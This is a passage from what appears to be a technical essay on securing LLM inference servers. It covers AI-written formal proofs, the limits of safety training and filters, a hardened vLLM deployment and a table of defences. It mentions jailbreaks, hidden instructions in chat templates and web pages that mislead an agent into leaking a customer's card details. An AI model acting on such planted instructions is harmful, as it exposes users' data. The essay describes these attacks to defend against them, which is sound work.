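A proof can rule out a class of bugs for every input it covers, which fuzzing cannot do. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, and the proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*).

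The team started with existing fuzz tests, and Claude proved that the tested programs wouldn't crash on any input within set limits, including inputs a fuzzer would never try. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 starting points in the libraries, inputs under 64 megabytes, and single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V, a family of processors. They don't show that the rest of each library is free of bugs. Rocq, a proof checker, verified every proof, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning.

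EconoTimes names no inference engine among the libraries, but llama.cpp is in OSS-Fuzz, so the same method could in principle apply to it. Its 2026 flaw in the GGUF reader came from false sizes, which even a small file can contain, so a proof for inputs under 64 megabytes could have exposed it. The same proof would have missed its tokenizer flaw, which needed more than two billion tokens.

Real engines also differ from the programs in the project. They run many threads, usually on x86 or Arm processors, and do most of their arithmetic on GPUs. Even a model with half a billion parameters takes up about a gigabyte at two bytes per parameter. The slowdowns and crashes that GRIEF found depend on several requests arriving together, which a proof about a single-threaded program doesn't address.

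Other teams have removed some of these limits, though not for model-serving code. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof about a complete Linux program on x86. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents at Google DeepMind proved security properties of the Signal messaging protocol's software for Arm processors. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines that people still have to trust.

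Those trusted lines include the specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that writing the specification has become the bottleneck now that AI can do much of the proving. "The program never crashes" is easy to state, but proving it would not have ruled out the `trust_remote_code` flaws. To rule them out, someone would have had to specify that no code from a repository runs without the user's consent, and list every way such code could start.

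### Safety training, prompt filters and patches

Safety training changes what a model is likely to write, so it can help only against attacks that depend on the model's output. It can't stop a malicious pickle file, which runs code while the weights are still loading, or a hostile message to an internal port, which never reaches the model. It also can't stop a crafted video that attacks the decoder before any frame reaches the model.

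A prompt filter has the same weakness. It checks text for harmful requests, so it can miss a hostile video link surrounded by harmless text. If the filter is itself a language model, it also needs its own engine and model file, which gives an attacker more code to target.

Training the model can help a little against mixed attacks, because it might then refuse to write the code that an attack on vLLM's `eval()` flaw needed.

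Patching doesn't stop jailbreaks, because it fixes flaws in the code and jailbreaks don't use those flaws. When an operator updates vLLM, the new version loads the same weights, so a prompt that produced a forbidden answer before the update will probably still produce one.

Limiting the damage a system can do is the main defence that works against both software break-ins and manipulation of the model. If an agent can't contact unknown sites, it can't send them a customer's card details, whether an intruder has taken over its software or instructions on a web page have misled the model. This limit doesn't stop a chatbot from giving dangerous advice, because in that case the answer itself is harmful.

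### A company that serves a downloaded model

Suppose a company downloads an open model that accepts images and video, and uses vLLM to offer it to paying customers from two GPU machines.

It first downloads the model to a virtual machine that holds no keys and has no route to the servers. There it checks the publisher's signature, if there is one, and compares the chat template with the original developer's. It rejects the model if the weights come only as pickle files or if the model needs `trust_remote_code`. It then records a hash of every file and copies the files to storage that the servers can read but not change. The servers never download a model themselves, so a later change to the public repository can't affect them.

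Customers connect to a reverse proxy, which checks their login, limits their requests and forwards only chat messages. A separate media service downloads the images and videos in those messages, decodes them in a sandbox and gives vLLM plain frames. vLLM therefore doesn't need to contact the internet, so the company can block all of vLLM's outbound connections without working out which ones are legitimate. The GPU machines communicate over a private network and run under accounts with no cloud keys.

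The drawbacks are three more systems to run, a delay for each video and slower adoption of new models. A small company might drop the media service by accepting only text.

| Entry point | Remove the function | Limit access | Limit damage | Establish origin | Find bugs first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model file | Accept only safetensors | Let only chosen staff add models | Open new files on the isolated machine | Signature and recorded hashes | Fuzz the file reader |
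| Configuration and repository code | Keep `trust_remote_code` off | As above | As above | A signature that covers every file | Search for missing consent checks |
| Chat template | Run it in a template sandbox | As above | Restrict the model's tools | Compare with the original | Read it for hidden instructions |
| Request | Turn off unused features | Proxy, login and request limits | Decode media in a separate sandbox | Login shows who sent it, not whether it is safe | Fuzz decoders and test requests together |
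| Internal message | Replace pickle with a data-only format | Private network and firewall | Keep keys off the GPU machines | Check a code made with a shared secret | Search for uses of pickle |
| Model output | Never run it as code | Limit who can use risky tools | Give each tool few rights | A proof of inference shows only which model wrote it | Test parsers with hostile output |
| Dependency | Remove unused packages | Install only from an internal copy | Block outbound connections | Pin versions and hashes | Follow each project's advisories |

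### Following one flaw through the layers

To exploit CVE-2026-22778, the video flaw in vLLM, an attacker who has paid for an account could send an ordinary chat message with a link to a crafted video.

The proxy lets the message through because the login is valid and the address is approved. The model's signature doesn't help, because the video came from the customer. The model's safety training doesn't help either, because the model hasn't started. Turning video off would have stopped the attack at this point.

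When video is enabled, the media service downloads the file and its decoder writes outside the memory it set aside. The decoder runs in a different process from vLLM, with its own memory layout, so the address in vLLM's error message doesn't help the attacker get past address randomization. The most likely result is that the media service crashes and restarts.

If the attacker gains code execution, the sandbox has to contain them. The sandboxed process holds the attacker's own video and perhaps a few from other customers, but no weights or conversations. It has access to the internet, so the company must block its route to the private network, except for the one connection that carries frames to vLLM. The attacker can send false frames over that connection, but vLLM needs only simple code to read them.

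Only a patch removes the flaw. Updating vLLM to version 0.14.1 would fix vLLM's copy of the decoder but not the one in the media service, which the company has to update separately.
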